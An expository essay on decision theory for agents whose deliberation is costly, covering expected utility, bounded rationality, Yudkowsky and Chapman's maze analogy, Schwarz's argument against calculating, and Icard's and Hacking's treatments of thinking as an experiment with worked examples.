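# Decision Theory for Agents Whose Thinking Has a Cost

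## What decision theory asks of an agent, and what it assumes about thinking

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their actions will lead to. Its descriptive branch explains the choices people actually make, while its normative branch sets out which choices are rational given what the agent believes and wants. The usual normative rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Working out which act that is takes time and effort, which agents generally care about. The thinking therefore seems to be part of the decision, and it is not obvious that the rule still holds, or still picks out one thing to do, when the thinking is included.

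Bradley (2015) gives a simple example in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. Someone has an appointment and can walk or take a bus. Walking will get them there a little late regardless of traffic. The bus costs the price of a ticket and will get them there early if traffic is light but very late if it is heavy. Walking and taking the bus are the acts. Heavy and light traffic are the states, the conditions outside the person's control that affect how things turn out. Each act in each state leads to an outcome. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and a probability is a number for how confident the agent is that a state is the actual one.

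| | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Light traffic (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. For an act A, with states S₁ to Sₙ and outcomes O₁ to Oₙ:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P(S_j)\,u(O_j)$$

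For the bus this comes to 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for walking, so the person should take the bus. If p is the probability of heavy traffic, the bus is worth 1 − 3p, which is better than walking as long as p is below two thirds.

Hardly anyone has such numbers in mind, and the theory does not require them to. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes the usual justification, a kind of theorem that starts from preferences alone. If an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions (for instance, it never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), then there are probabilities and utilities on which it always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Such an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, however it actually makes its choices.

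### A rule about acts

So the rule does not require the agent to calculate. A commuter who boards the bus out of habit complies with it as well as one who boards after working out the sum. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Bounded Rationality*, says that the rule only ranks the acts and leaves open how the agent arrives at one. He treats the opposite view as a common misunderstanding. A person walking to the shop for soap could at any moment turn round, break into a run or check their shoelaces, and some critics take the rule to require a review of all these options and all their consequences at every step, which nobody could do.

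Philosophers distinguish a standard of correctness, which states what makes a choice right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent actually follows to choose. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that expected utility could be a good standard but a bad procedure if most people are poor at estimating expected utilities and do better with heuristics, simple rules that use only part of the available information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares this to arithmetic, where Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct but no sensible teacher would use them to teach a child to add.

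Schwarz argues that people can meet the standard without calculating, and not just by luck, because methods that take little computation often lead reliably to the best act. A fielder can get to where a high ball will land without computing its trajectory, by moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range (the example is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's). Plans work similarly, since someone who has already decided to go to the shop can carry on unless they learn something surprising.

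Schwarz also suggests that people can decide with less effort by valuing the easy method itself. A soldier who cares about obeying orders maximises expected utility by obeying, with very little thought. This defends the rule too easily, because if every habit counts as valuable to the person who has it, it is hard to say what would violate the rule. Thoma reports a related worry about how finely agents may describe outcomes. A person who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c seems plainly irrational, unless the first a and the last a are treated as different outcomes. The fielder is better evidence, because whether the ball ends up in the glove does not depend on how the fielder feels about running.

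### What the standard theory takes for granted

Even if the agent need not calculate, the theory's verdict still depends on the agent's probabilities and utilities, and the theory assumes an idealized agent who has them. Bradley calls such agents "unbounded".

They are logically omniscient, to begin with. Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent already knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes. It comes with the laws of probability, which never allow a statement to be less probable than another statement that entails it. An agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic must then be certain of every theorem. How far this is from human powers comes out in an example of Christopher Cherniak's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells. To check just 140 independent beliefs for consistency, one would have to go through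 about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, some 20 billion years' work for a very fast supercomputer. (The entry calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The big number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways in which 140 statements can be true or false.)

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave the theory its standard modern form, knew about the problem. In a passage that Ian Hacking took up, Savage considers a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suspected it would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

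The theory also assumes that the agent has a complete list of options, but real people go to the shop and forget that they could buy soap. Savage's version requires even more, a "grand world" problem that spells out every circumstance the agent might care about. Real agents work with "small worlds", coarse sketches like the bus table. Thoma cites James Joyce's condition that an agent may rely on a sketch only with good reason to believe that the full problem would give the same answer. This is demanding, since it seems to require some grasp of the problem that was too big to handle. Thoma thinks that an agent might sensibly use the sketch even when fairly sure that the answers differ, if the sketch comes close enough and saves deliberation. In that case, the effort of deliberating already affects which choices are reasonable.

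The theory also assumes that comparing options takes no time or effort. The agent has a definite probability for every state and a definite utility for every outcome, all ready for use. Schwarz considers what building such a robot would require. With only 50 logically independent propositions, there are 2⁵⁰ complete descriptions of the world, a little over a quadrillion, and in general the robot must store a probability and a utility for each. Engineers can reduce the amount stored, for example by treating some propositions as irrelevant to others, but Schwarz adds that exact maximisation usually remains infeasible even then. Bradley points out that forming a judgement takes time and effort, so someone who tried to consider everything would run out of both before deciding.

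A bounded agent is one with limited time, memory and computing power, which takes in every person and every machine. Deliberation cost is what such an agent gives up, in time, effort or missed chances, by thinking before it acts. Bradley's table has no row for thinking, but it is easy to see what one would do. Suppose the traveller has to ponder for a while to arrive at those figures, and the delay costs 0.6 on the same scale. Pondering and then taking the bus comes to −1.1, which is worse than setting off on foot straight away. (Boarding the bus at once, at −0.5, beats both, and Schwarz notes that some uncalculated act generally does.)

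### Knight and Simon

The economist Frank Knight discussed the effort of deliberating in a footnote to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). The main text uses Alfred Marshall's example of a boy who picks and eats berries until the next one is no longer worth the trouble. Knight remarks that the boy does not deliberate very far, and approves, because "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberating takes more effort than it is worth. In another note, he says that people eat bread until they are full because stopping there is less work than calculating the ideal place to stop.

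Knight thought this did little harm to economics, because individual lapses tend to cancel out and the market as a whole behaves as though everyone had calculated precisely. That may be enough for a theory of prices, but it doesn't help the boy decide when to stop deliberating. Knight's paradoxical wording also leaves unclear in what sense the quick choice was irrational if it was the one worth making.

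In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon sought a different account of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. He called this "limited" rationality; the phrase "bounded rationality" dates from 1957. The classical account requires definite values for all outcomes, a complete ranking of them, and either certainty or definite probabilities about what follows from each option. Simon saw no evidence that people do or can perform the necessary computations in choices of any complexity. He acknowledged that his own evidence about what they do instead was casual, but he had tried an alternative on chess. From the middle of a game, sixteen further moves allow roughly 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a line that led to a clearly won position rather than the best move, he reduced the number to fewer than 100 in each of two positions.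 More generally, the chooser in his model searches until it finds an option that is good enough and takes it, a method now known as satisficing.

Simon anticipated that an economist might want to add the cost of searching for alternatives to the sum and maximise as before, and he answered that the organism generally does not know this cost. If it could measure the cost, he conceded, one could speak of an optimal amount of persistence. His answer goes further than Knight's footnote, because an agent can follow the advice to "stop when deliberation costs more than it is worth" only if it can tell when that is.

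### Three meanings of "universal"

The claim that decision theory is universal can mean at least three things, and whether any of this counts against it depends on which one someone means.

Decision theory applies the same standard to every agent, quick or slow, so a choice that fails to maximise expected utility is defective no matter who makes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual defence, which is that the ideal agent is like a frictionless surface in elementary physics. Real agents never match the ideal, but they can come nearer to it or fall further away. Critics reply that "ought" implies "can", and doubt that anyone falls short by failing to do what no one could do.

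A separate claim is that the theory settles, in every decision problem, which act is right or which acts tie for first place. This can fail even for agents whose thinking takes no time or effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite values, goods that can't readily be compared and imprecise probabilities among the standing challenges to expected utility theory. Schwarz illustrates the last of these with someone whose confidence in a statement H is only "between 0.2 and 0.8". A bet that wins £1.40 if H is true and loses £1 if it is false has an expected value of −£0.52 at one end of that range and +£0.92 at the other. On a popular view, the person may take the bet or decline it. They may also decline a second bet with the payoffs swapped, yet anyone who declines both has passed up a certain 40 pence. Bradley holds that where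 an agent cannot put a problem into the form of a table at all, the theory is "not false, but inapplicable". This defends the theory's truth but concedes that it gives no verdict in those cases.

The most practical claim, guidance, is that an agent can use the theory to choose. Scope can hold where guidance fails, as another of Schwarz's examples shows. Someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, and you have ten seconds. The answer is 181 and 457. You are able to say those words, and arithmetic you already accept implies that they are correct. By the standard of expected utility, which assumes logical omniscience, you should say them. That standard applies to you and gives a definite answer, but you can't use it to choose. If you divided by the primes in order, you would reach 181 on the forty-second attempt, which leaves about a quarter of a second per division, and knowing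 that you ought to maximise expected utility does not speed up the search.

One could object that you should act on the confidence you actually have, which is spread thinly over a great many pairs of numbers, so a wild guess is the best you can do. That sounds sensible, but it drops logical omniscience and the ordinary laws of probability, since you are now less than certain of a truth of arithmetic. Someone then has to explain what laws your confidence should obey instead. One could also deny that the winning answer was ever an option for you. Schwarz says it surely was, which is right in the sense that you were physically able to say it, but you had no way to tell it from the wrong answers. Simon's chess player has the same trouble for a whole game. Every position is in fact won, lost or drawn, but the player can tell which for only some of them.

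## The maze, where a best route exists but cannot be found

"Take the shortest route" is correct advice for anyone who wants to leave a maze with as little walking as possible, but a walker without a map cannot follow it. Anyone can follow the advice "Keep your left hand on the wall", even in the dark, though it rarely leads along the shortest route. Expected utility theory may be like the first piece of advice, in that it correctly describes the best choice but doesn't help an agent find it.

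The comparison appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), an essay on whether there is one correct way to reason. It responds to a Twitter exchange in which David Chapman, who writes the online book *Meaningness*, objected to any claim that there is an ultimate criterion for judging thought and action correct or optimal. Julia Galef, another writer on reasoning, answered that there is one correct model in theory. She said that no single rule could approximate it in practice, but that people can collect tricks that seem to bring them closer. Chapman then suggested that the real disagreement might be over whether a normative theory that nobody can achieve, even in principle, is a good thing. Yudkowsky added the maze himself, as none of the remarks he quotes mentions one.

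### What a hand on the wall guarantees

Wall-following works if the wall the walker touches at the start connects to the exit. The walker follows that wall in and out of any dead ends and reaches the exit before returning to the start, going down each corridor at most twice, once along each side. The rule requires no memory, and Yudkowsky recommends it for agents who can't always remember their paths.

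Wall-following fails when the walker's hand is on an island, a block of wall that connects to nothing else, because the walker then circles the same block forever. *Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies Using Gated Recurrent Units In NEAT* (2019) calls the method unsuitable indoors because buildings often contain loops or disjoint sections. The method is also slow. The paper describes a remedy for robots that can sense a signal from their target. The robot records the signal's strength when it hits an obstacle and leaves the wall only when the signal has peaked above that level, which means the robot has got closer to the target.

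Yudkowsky imagines the owner of the maze truthfully telling a walker who follows the left-hand rule that the next right turn is on the shortest route. If the walker can't rule out islands, going left may still be wiser, because a single departure from the rule can lead to one. A walker who knows that all the walls connect can safely turn right. The turn leads into the part of the maze that contains the exit, and the walker can resume the rule there and find the exit without first exploring the branches on the left.

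Trémaux's method, named after a nineteenth-century French engineer, works in mazes with islands and loops, but the walker needs chalk to mark each corridor every time they go down it. They never enter a corridor that already has two marks. At a new junction they take any unmarked corridor. If an unmarked corridor brings them to a junction they have already visited, they turn round and go back along it. If they return to a junction along a corridor they have used before, they take an unmarked corridor if there is one, and otherwise one with a single mark. In any finite maze whose corridors all connect, the walker either finds the exit or ends up back at the start having walked every corridor exactly twice, so the walk is never longer than twice the total length of the corridors. It can still be very wasteful, because the exit may be ten steps from the start and the walker may cover nearly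 the whole maze before trying the corridor that leads to it.

### Three corridors

Suppose that three corridors, 10, 20 and 40 steps long, leave a junction, and that the exit is equally likely to be at the end of each. A walker who picks the wrong corridor has to walk back. If the walker cares only about the number of steps, the possibilities are as follows.

| | Exit after 10 | Exit after 20 | Exit after 40 | Average |
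|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shortest route | 10 | 20 | 40 | 23.3 |
| Shortest corridor first | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Longest corridor first | 130 | 100 | 40 | 90 |

The 100 in the second row, for example, is 10 steps out and 10 back, then 20 out and 20 back, then 40 out. The other four orders average between 50 and 90 steps, so a walker without a map does best to try the shortest corridor first. A wall-follower takes the corridors in whatever order they lie, which averages 70 steps if every arrangement is equally likely.

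A map would save no steps if the exit is at the end of the shortest corridor, 20 if it is at the end of the middle one, and 60 if it is at the end of the longest. The average saving is 26.7 steps, so reading the map is worthwhile only if it takes less time and effort than walking that far.

"Shortest first" is right here only because the three chances are equal. In general, the walker should divide each corridor's length by the probability that the exit is there, and try the corridors in order from the lowest result to the highest. (To see why, take two consecutive corridors in the order, with lengths *a* and *b* and probabilities *p* and *q*. Trying the first before the second wastes 2*a* steps with probability *q*, while the reverse wastes 2*b* steps with probability *p*. The corridor of length *a* should therefore come first if *a*/*p* is less than *b*/*q*.) If the longest corridor has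 probability 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the ratios are 50 for the longest, 100 for the shortest and 200 for the middle one. Trying them in that order takes 53 steps on average, against 85 for shortest first.

### Two readings of the maze

On Yudkowsky's reading, the shortest route is the standard for judging every rule, even rules that are stated without it. He compares it to the Carnot cycle in physics, an ideal engine that nobody can build and whose efficiency no real heat engine can exceed. Length is a property of routes, and what he calls recipes only tend to produce shorter or longer ones. A walker who realises that the left-hand rule wastes steps may write a phone app that counts steps and maps the maze. The app is better because its routes are shorter, which anyone can check without knowing how it works, but nobody can walk a shorter route than the one on the owner's map.

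Yudkowsky distinguishes the shortest route from the best one. Someone in a wheelchair needs to avoid stairs, and someone with a bicycle may do better on a longer path. Much like Schwarz, he also thinks critics often mistake the ideal for an instruction to carry it out every time.

Chapman argues for the opposite reading in his book, though he doesn't use the maze example. In *Acting on the truth* he grants that the mathematics of optimal choice is conceptually trivial, but the number of steps needed to apply it grows exponentially, or faster, with the number of possible actions and outcomes. People use heuristics instead, and in general nobody can say when a heuristic will work or how far wrong it may go. The calculation also covers only the possibilities that someone has listed. (The calculation for the three corridors is wrong if a gardener has left a side gate open.) Chapman concludes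 that such theories are inadequate accounts both of what people should do and of what they actually do.

In *Rationalism's responses to trouble*, he dismisses the reply that an impossible method is still correct in principle. He believes that most of the operations involved are impossible even in principle, though he offers intuitions rather than a proof. He calls formal methods hugely valuable in *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, but rejects the claim that there is a fixed criterion of rationality to which people should conform as nearly as they can. His main complaint is that believing in such a criterion misleads people in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some epistemologists similarly deny that complete consistency is the right standard for beliefs when nobody can check for it.

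The corridors give some support to each side. The walker can see that 50 steps are better than 90 without knowing the shortest route, and Yudkowsky accepts that someone could, with effort, only ever compare one recipe with another. But the map saves 26.7 steps, which is the difference between the 50 steps of the best mapless order and the 23.3 of the shortest route. Without the 23.3, the walker couldn't tell how much the map is worth, so a standard that the walker cannot meet can still help with a choice the walker faces. However, the walker can work out the 23.3 only because the example lists every possibility, and real mazes come with no such list.

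Chapman's claim that nobody can say when heuristics work is too strong, at least for wall-following. In *Where Wall-Following Works*, Fox (2013) compared a simple wall-following rule with a full Bayesian calculation for an agent mapping its surroundings. The Bayesian calculation considers possible future states of the agent's model of the world and chooses actions by how much they should reduce the agent's uncertainty. The environments came from Ising models, physics models in which each cell of a grid tends to match its neighbours, and some settings produce environments that resemble typical robotics mazes. In these environments, wall-following tended to approximate the optimal actions with far less computation.

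The result favors heuristics, but Fox needed to compare them with the full calculation to establish it, which is how Yudkowsky thinks ideals should be used. The result also concerns mapping, which is more forgiving than escaping because a mapper stuck circling an island still maps the island.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A walker may not know the shortest route because there is no map, because there is no time to work out the route from the map, or because the walker doesn't know the best method for working it out. Ordinary expected utility theory works well when there is no map, and also when time is short if the costs and benefits are known. Whether it works is in doubt only when the walker doesn't know which method is best.

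Without a map, the walker doesn't know where the exit is, and decision theory is meant for this kind of uncertainty. Under the theory, the walker should try the corridors in the order with the lowest expected number of steps, which is easy to do, rather than take the shortest route. The analogy is unfair to decision theory here, because its standard is the 50 steps achievable on the available evidence. The 23.3 figure matters only in deciding whether to get more evidence.

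**A map but no time.** The map contains everything the walker needs, so a logically omniscient agent would already know the way and would walk to the exit. A real walker has to work out the route, just as one has to work out the prime factors of 82,717. The walker can treat reading the map as one more act, which counts as *c* steps. The total is then 23.3 + *c* steps with the map and 50 without it.

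The walker need not know exactly how long reading the map will take. Suppose it takes as long as walking 10 steps half the time and 60 steps the other half. The average is 35 steps, which is more than the map saves. But the walker can also read for 10 steps' worth of time and give up if the answer hasn't come. Half the time this takes 33.3 steps in total, and half the time it takes 60, so the average is 46.7, which is better than ignoring the map. We can derive this plan from expected utility theory once we have the figures and relax logical omniscience, so that the walker may be uncertain about what the map implies.

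**Not knowing how best to work it out.** A deliberation strategy is a complete rule for what to compute, in what order, when to stop and how to act on the result. "Read for 10 steps' worth, then give up" is a simple one. The walker could instead trace the map backwards from the exit, trace it forwards from the junction, or shade in the dead ends. The walker could also check only whether the exit is at the end of the longest corridor, which would bring the average down to 30 steps, so the check is worth up to 20 steps' time. Which strategy is quickest may depend on the details of the map, which the walker hasn't read yet.

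If the walker has good estimates from earlier mazes, it can do the same calculation as before. If not, it has to think to arrive at estimates, and some ways of doing that thinking are better than others. Perhaps the walker always has some rough estimate and should act on it, which would make the problem one of ordinary uncertainty again. But the advice is then only as good as the starting estimate, and a walker who wants to improve that estimate first has to decide how.

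### How people search

Kryven, Yu and colleagues, in *Adventures of human planners in Maze Search Task*, tested how closely people's searches match the best plan. They recruited 120 people online and excluded from the analysis one who repeatedly failed a quiz on the instructions. Each person played 40 mazes. A maze had two to five dark rooms, and the player could see into a room only from certain positions. The exit was equally likely to be under any dark square, and players were told to reach it in as few steps as possible.

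The researchers calculated the expected number of steps for each plan with this formula:

$$Q(N) = p\,(s + e) + (1-p)\,\min_{c} Q(c)$$

Here N is a place from which the player can see into a room, and p is the probability that the exit is in that room. The number of steps from the start to N is s, and e is the expected number of further steps if the exit is in the room. The last term covers the case where it isn't, and assumes that the player then continues in the best way. In the simple case of the three corridors, trying the shortest first gives ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × (½ × 40 + ½ × 100) = 50.

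Always following the best plan would take 413.6 steps on average over the whole experiment. Following the crude rule of opening the biggest room next, however far away it is, would take 436.6. People took 458.8, about 11% more than the best plan. In one maze with two rooms, 67% of them went to the closer room first, although the best plan starts with the bigger one.

Kryven and colleagues also compared eight models of how the players chose. The most successful one combined expected steps with some random error, distorted probabilities, and a discount that makes later stages of the search count for less. It was the best model for only 25% of the players. A rule that weighs a room's distance against its size was the best for about a fifth. When asked about their strategies, around half the players said they went to the closest room first. Others said they preferred bigger rooms, but the rule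 of choosing the biggest room was the best model for very few players.

The players did worse than a crude rule, but this doesn't necessarily mean they planned badly, because the step counts leave out the time spent thinking. The best plan would have saved them about 45 steps over 40 mazes, or just over one step per maze. Players took about 0.46 seconds for each step along a corridor, so the saving would have been roughly half a second per maze. They already spent an average of 1.8 seconds on the starting square, and a maze with five rooms has 120 possible orders to consider. For someone who only wanted to finish quickly, planning better would probably not have been worth the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the players were in fact limiting their thinking for this reason, because the instructions told them to save steps and the researchers did not vary the cost of thinking.

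### Where the analogy breaks down

The length of a route does not include the effort of finding it, so Yudkowsky can say that the shortest route is the same whoever is walking and however they look for it. But the effort of following a deliberation strategy includes the thinking it prescribes. The best strategy therefore corresponds to the 50 steps of the best mapless search, and the 23.3 steps correspond to doing the right thing without thinking.

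Yudkowsky describes the left-hand rule as the wisest one "given your current resources", which assumes that rules for walkers with limited memory can be ranked. Knowing the shortest route is not enough to rank them. Wall-following does well in some mazes and loops forever in others, so comparing it with Trémaux's method also requires knowing which mazes the walker is likely to meet and how much trouble it is to use chalk. Yudkowsky suspects that there are laws about which recipes suit which circumstances, but he does not claim to know them.

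There may also be no best strategy to find. A finite maze with a way out has a shortest route. The walker can shorten any route that passes through the same junction twice by cutting out the loop, so the shortest route must be one without repeats. There are only finitely many of those, so one must be at least as short as all the others. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a maze does not contain an infinite sequence of ever-better roads, but this depends on the maze being finite. When deliberating, by contrast, an agent may have infinitely many strategies, and in some problems every strategy is slightly worse than another one.

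## Is it ever rational to calculate? Uncertainty about one's own conclusions

In the maze, reading the map was worthwhile if it took less effort than walking 26.7 steps. But a walker who reads the map then takes a route they could have taken without reading it. If taking that route without reading the map counts as an option, it is better than reading the map first by exactly the effort of reading. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz generalises this into an argument that an agent who maximises expected utility should never calculate if calculating takes any effort.

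### The argument against calculating

An agent at a fork has three options: Left, Right and Calculate. Calculating means working out the expected utilities of Left and Right and then taking the option with the higher one. The utility of the outcome depends on whether the world is Bright or Dark. Schwarz uses letters for the utilities, but numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose Bright and Dark are equally probable and calculating lowers utility by 1.

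| | Bright (0.5) | Dark (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Right | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Calculate, then go Left | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The argument rests on three assumptions. First, calculating always ends in an act that the agent could have taken directly. Second, going Left after calculating has the same outcome as going Left directly, minus the utility lost by calculating. This excludes unusual cases, such as those where someone rewards the agent for calculating. Third, the result of the calculation is probabilistically independent of whether the world is Bright or Dark. This seems reasonable because the result depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities, which are the same in either world.

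Let *q* be the agent's probability that the calculation will favour Left, and *c* the cost. Then

$$EU(\text{Calculate}) = q\,[EU(\text{Left}) - c] + (1-q)\,[EU(\text{Right}) - c]$$

With the numbers above, this is 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 2*q*, which is at most 5, while going Left is worth 6. In general, an average of two numbers is never higher than the larger of them, so calculating is always worse than the better of the two direct acts.

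Schwarz admits that independence can fail, though he thinks the exceptions are highly unusual. For example, a hiker's calculation might draw on hunches that reflect clouds she never consciously noticed. A result in favour of Left would then be evidence that the world is Bright. But she would be using the calculation as a sort of barometer, and nobody doubts that consulting a barometer can be worthwhile.

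### Comparing calculation with instinct

One might object that Calculate doesn't belong on the same list as Left and Right, because it is a way of choosing an act. Other ways include trusting one's instincts and picking the act whose worst possible outcome is best. If nobody can go Left without using some such method, we should compare calculating only with the other methods.

In the example, this gives sensible results. Suppose the agent's instincts favour Left seven times out of ten and cost nothing to follow. Following them is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, which is better than a calculation that costs 1 but worse than one that costs 0.5. Choosing by the worst case leads to Right, because its worst outcome is 3 and Left's is 2. That choice is worth only 4, less than either calculation.

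Schwarz is not convinced that an agent must choose a decision process before choosing an act. That choice would need its own process, and so on without end, and people plainly don't do this. If the series can stop at a choice among processes, he sees no reason why it can't stop one step earlier, with the agent choosing Left. A person at a real fork seems able to go left, go right or sit down and work it out. Whatever the person does will have some psychological explanation, but this is equally true of all three options. Schwarz allows that someone might still rescue the objection.

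The comparison above relies on knowing that Left is worth 6 and Right 4. An engineer designing a robot for such forks can use these figures, and so can an onlooker judging the robot's choices. But an agent at the fork who knew them would just go Left, and an agent who didn't must be uncertain what the calculation would recommend. Schwarz makes a similar point about the economist and computer scientist Joseph Halpern's models, in which an agent chooses an algorithm before it acts. The agents in those models are unsure what the algorithms will output, and it is not obvious how a coherent agent could be unsure of that.

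### An agent who already knows the answer

This leads to the reply Schwarz finds more promising. The agent at the fork knows its own probabilities and utilities, which imply that Left is worth 6 and Right 4. A logically omniscient agent is certain of this too, so *q* is 1, and calculating means giving up utility to find out something the agent already knows. Independence also holds, but only because a certainty is independent of everything.

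The £100 offer for the prime factors of 82,717 shows how strange this is. A coherent agent who is certain of elementary arithmetic says "181 and 457" at once and collects the money. It should refuse to pay even a penny for a calculator.

Being slightly unsure of the premises leaves little room for doubt about the conclusion. If a conclusion follows from two premises and the agent's credence in each is above 0.9, its credence in the conclusion must be above 0.8. (An exercise in *Bounded Rationality* gives 0.81, which is the figure for independent premises.) According to the same chapter, if two ideal agents played chess and cared only about winning, they would agree to a draw, or one of them would resign before the first move.

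Schwarz concludes that anyone who has a use for calculation either doesn't know their own probabilities and utilities or is probabilistically incoherent. He doubts that the first is the usual problem, since it is unclear how people could calculate with probabilities and utilities they don't know. An example in *Bounded Rationality* supports him. Someone is about to roll three dice and offers you a choice of two bets. One pays £1,000 if the dice add up to at least 10, and the other pays £1,000 if they all show different numbers. You know that the dice are fair and independent, and you know your own mind, but you probably can't tell at once which bet is better. Of the 216 possible rolls, 135 add up to at least 10 and 120 show three different numbers. Picking a bet at random is worth about £590 on average, while counting the rolls and picking the better bet is worth £625.

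But he may be too quick to dismiss ignorance of one's own mind. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) describes a driver choosing between two highways. With a little time, the driver can recall past traffic at that hour, or some roadworks. The driver already had these memories, but they did not affect the choice until the driver thought about them. Much everyday deliberation consists partly of this kind of recall, although recall doesn't help with the dice.

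If calculation is only for incoherent agents, we can't assume they should calculate whenever doing so maximises expected utility. Schwarz thinks we first need a good model of agents with bounded rationality.

### Savage, Hacking and Good

The bet on a remote digit of π raises the same problem. It comes from Savage's *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), which left open whether to change the theory or only the way people try to use it. In his 1954 book, Savage had already considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

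Icard separates the problem of describing the state of mind of somebody who knows what π is but not what its remote digits are from the problem of saying which ways of deliberating are worth the resources they use. He considers the second problem more pressing and thinks it can be solved without settling the first. That is true for someone who assesses an agent from outside, as with the robot at the fork. But he acknowledges that an agent assessing its own deliberation needs beliefs about how its beliefs are likely to change as it thinks.

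In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, a reply to Savage in the same issue of the journal, Hacking proposed that a person may be less confident of B than of A, even though A implies B, until they have established the implication. In his practical example, a scientist needs a quantity that would take hours of computer time to calculate exactly, and estimates it from random simulations instead. Deciding to do this may take ten minutes with a pencil. Hacking thought it sensible to ignore those ten minutes, since practical estimates of cost are only accurate to within one or two per cent.

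Icard agrees about the scientist but asks how one can know in general that the cost of planning is small enough to ignore. In his version of the example, the scientist has to report whether a road will be icy, and the chance of ice is 50%. A correct warning is worth 15 and a false one −20, while a correct all-clear is worth 10 and a false one −25. Exact calculation costs 2.5 and has a 60% chance of not finishing, but if it finishes, it is right nine times out of ten. Simulation also costs 2.5 and is right three times out of four. The scientist can first check whether the exact calculation would finish, at a cost of 1.

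Issuing a warning without further thought is worth −2.5, starting on the exact calculation −0.4, and simulating 1.25. Checking first and then choosing the method accordingly is worth 2.35. (Icard's figures for simulating and for checking first are −1.125 and 0.825 because of an arithmetic slip, but checking first comes out best either way.) Here the planning costs 40% as much as the simulation, which is too much to ignore, but planning is still worthwhile.

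These calculations treat thinking like an experiment, an idea that Icard credits to the statistician I. J. Good. Good let a person's probabilities change through thought alone and called such probabilities dynamic. He had also proved in 1967 that, under the usual assumptions, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected utility of the choice. If thinking works like gathering evidence, an agent can weigh how much it improves the choice against its cost.

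Suppose the agent at the fork hasn't yet worked out the expected utilities. It gives 50% credence to Left being worth 6 and Right 4, and 50% to the reverse.

| | Left is worth 6, Right 4 (0.5) | Left is worth 4, Right 6 (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Right | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Calculate | 6 − *c* | 6 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

Acting at once is worth 5 and calculating is worth 6 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of calculating, so calculating is better if *c* is less than 1. If *c* is exactly 1, as in the original case, the agent may do either. An agent who thinks one option is more likely to be better gains less from calculating. If its credence that Left is better is 0.9, going Left at once is worth 5.8, and calculating is better only if *c* is less than 0.2.

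Schwarz's formula gives a different answer, that calculating is worth only 4 when *q* is one half and the cost is 1, as though the calculation sent the agent Left or Right at random. But this agent expects the calculation to favour Left only if Left is better. The agent is unsure about the arithmetic as well as the weather, and the result of the calculation depends on the arithmetic.

### What the repair needs

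The columns of this last table are not ordinary states of the world. With the original utilities, Left is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2, which is 6 and could not have been anything else. An agent who gives credence 0.5 to its being 4 gives that credence to a falsehood of arithmetic. (With only two states this is hard to imagine, but it is easy with two thousand.)

We can describe such an agent as breaking the laws of probability, or we can keep the laws and add impossible worlds to the list of possibilities. An impossible world is a complete description of how things might be that contains a hidden contradiction. In one of these worlds, 181 × 457 is 82,707. The table is then consistent with the laws, because its two columns are different worlds and the credences add up to 1. Icard notes that Hacking's paper is often cited as the first to suggest adding impossible worlds.

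Deciding which impossible worlds to allow is difficult. If any list of statements counts as a world, some worlds make "A and B" true and A false, so an agent could be more confident of "A and B" than of A alone. The laws of probability would no longer rule out anything. If we allow only worlds without any contradiction, however deeply hidden, the agent must again be logically omniscient.

The agent's present beliefs must also match, on average, the beliefs it expects to have after thinking. They do in the table, where the agent values Left at 5 and expects to value it at 6 or 4 with equal probability once it has calculated. Icard applies this condition to thinking in general, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who held that someone who expects an inquiry to violate it must regard the inquiry as something like brainwashing. People sometimes see their own thinking this way. A student may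 know, for example, that an hour's thought about when to start an essay always persuades them to start tomorrow, and the sums above don't apply to that hour.

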